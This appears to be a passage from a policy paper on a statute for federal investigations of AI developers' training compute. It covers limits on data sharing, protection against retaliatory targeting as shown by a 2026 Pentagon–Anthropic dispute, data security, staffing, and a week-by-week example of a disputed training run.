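Limits on how the agency uses and shares what it collects need careful drafting. Under CIRCIA, regulators generally can't use a company's reports, or its answers to a written request, to take action against it. A company loses that protection if it waits for a subpoena, which gives it a good reason to answer the request. A compute statute can't copy this rule in full, because its purpose is to enforce the threshold. It could let the agency use the material to enforce the threshold, but share it with prosecutors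 only for cases about false statements or destroyed evidence. Under tax law, once the Internal Revenue Service has referred someone to the Justice Department for prosecution, it can't issue or enforce a summons about that person while the referral is in effect. A similar clause would stop prosecutors from using the agency's subpoenas to build a criminal case.

### Could officials use these powers against a company they dislike?

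The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows why developers might worry about this. Anthropic's contracts barred using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and Anthropic refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude was a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

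The Pentagon relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal, so two courts reviewed the designations and reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26 and later found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. "The record is slim," Lin wrote of the government's evidence in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

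The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, refusing in April to suspend the other designation, which it thought posed only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk reported. In September it upheld that designation 2 to 1, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

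Both sides of the argument over compute investigations can cite these rulings. Officials acted against a developer within days of a contract dispute, and an appeals court let one of the designations stand. But a judge ruled against the other 23 days after Hegseth's formal determination, and the government had to produce its evidence. A compute investigation would also give officials less room for judgment. Judges often defer to the military on whether a supplier is a security risk, because that is partly a prediction, but they can check an operation count against the logs.

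The larger danger is harassment through repeated demands. A published rule for choosing companies would reduce it, especially if the agency had to explain in each request why it chose that company under the rule. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish how many requests and subpoenas it issues each year, and a compute agency should do the same.

The statute should also keep compute disputes separate from federal contracts. CISA's proposed rule would require its director to refer serious noncompliance to an official who can bar companies from government business. After the Anthropic dispute, a compute statute should omit this referral, because losing contracts can do a company great damage before a court rules. Even with these protections, a determined administration could write a rule that is neutral in wording but in practice applies to only one company, so developers should be able to challenge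 the rule itself.

### Theft, cost and expertise

An agency that held every developer's logs would attract spies. In January 2024, an intruder got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied them, but warned the plants that it was possible. The best protection is to collect less. If officials read logs on the developer's premises, a thief who broke into the agency would find totals and chip counts, which rivals would like to see but couldn't use to run a model. CIRCIA requires security suited to a "moderate impact" breach, but a compute statute should require the government's "high impact" standard.

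The agency's costs should be modest. Ten engineers and lawyers at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, about 2% of the price of the chips in the worked case. Fees could pay for this, but only if the statute authorizes it. The FRONTIER Act's fee clause would cover only the cost of registering developers.

Finding those engineers is harder, since AI companies can pay far more than a government. The agency could hire contractors for disputed cases and share a team with other states, as long as the statute let them exchange confidential records. Requiring companies to keep logs in a standard format would also let a small staff do more. The staff would still need at least one person who had run large training jobs, because someone without that experience could easily accept a false explanation for low utilization.

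### The disputed run, from first letter to court order

Suppose Congress has passed a statute with these clauses, including the exception for cloud providers. The developer in the worked case reports 8 × 10^25 operations, but it rented enough compute for a run of 10^26, so the agency's selection rule requires a check.

| Time | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Week 0 | The agency sends the developer a written request, and sends preservation notices to the developer and its cloud provider. |
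| Week 2 | The developer answers that training stopped on day 23 of the rental. It sends a summary but no logs. |
| Week 3 | The agency subpoenas the developer's logs, invoices and checkpoint list, and the provider's chip-hours and hourly power readings. |
| Week 5 | The provider hands over its records and lets officials count the chips. The readings show no change after day 23. |
| Week 7 | The developer produces its invoices and scheduler records but withholds the training log, arguing that token counts are trade secrets. |
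| Week 9 | Negotiations fail, and the attorney general asks a federal court to enforce the subpoena. |
| Week 22 | The judge orders the developer to let officials read the log on its premises within two weeks. |

If the provider had refused to let officials count the chips, the agency could have applied for a warrant in week 5 and probably entered within days.

The 13 weeks in court are plausible but not guaranteed. The D.C. Circuit took almost seven months to decide the Anthropic case, even though it had agreed in April that a fast decision was needed, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. The salt companies held out for more than two years. Congress could speed up a compute case by borrowing from the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders, which would send disputes to one trial court and require that court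 to set a schedule within ten days. An appeal could still add a year if a higher court suspended the judge's order, but the preservation notice would remain in force and the agency would already have the provider's readings.

If the log ends at 50 trillion tokens, the developer's report was false. If it ends at 33 trillion, the developer still has to explain what the chips were doing after day 23, for example by showing that they were serving customers. If the developer has no records of that work, the agency can apply the 40% assumption, and the developer can contest the result before a judge. If the developer refuses to show the log, daily fines begin when the judge's deadline passes, 24 weeks after the first letter.
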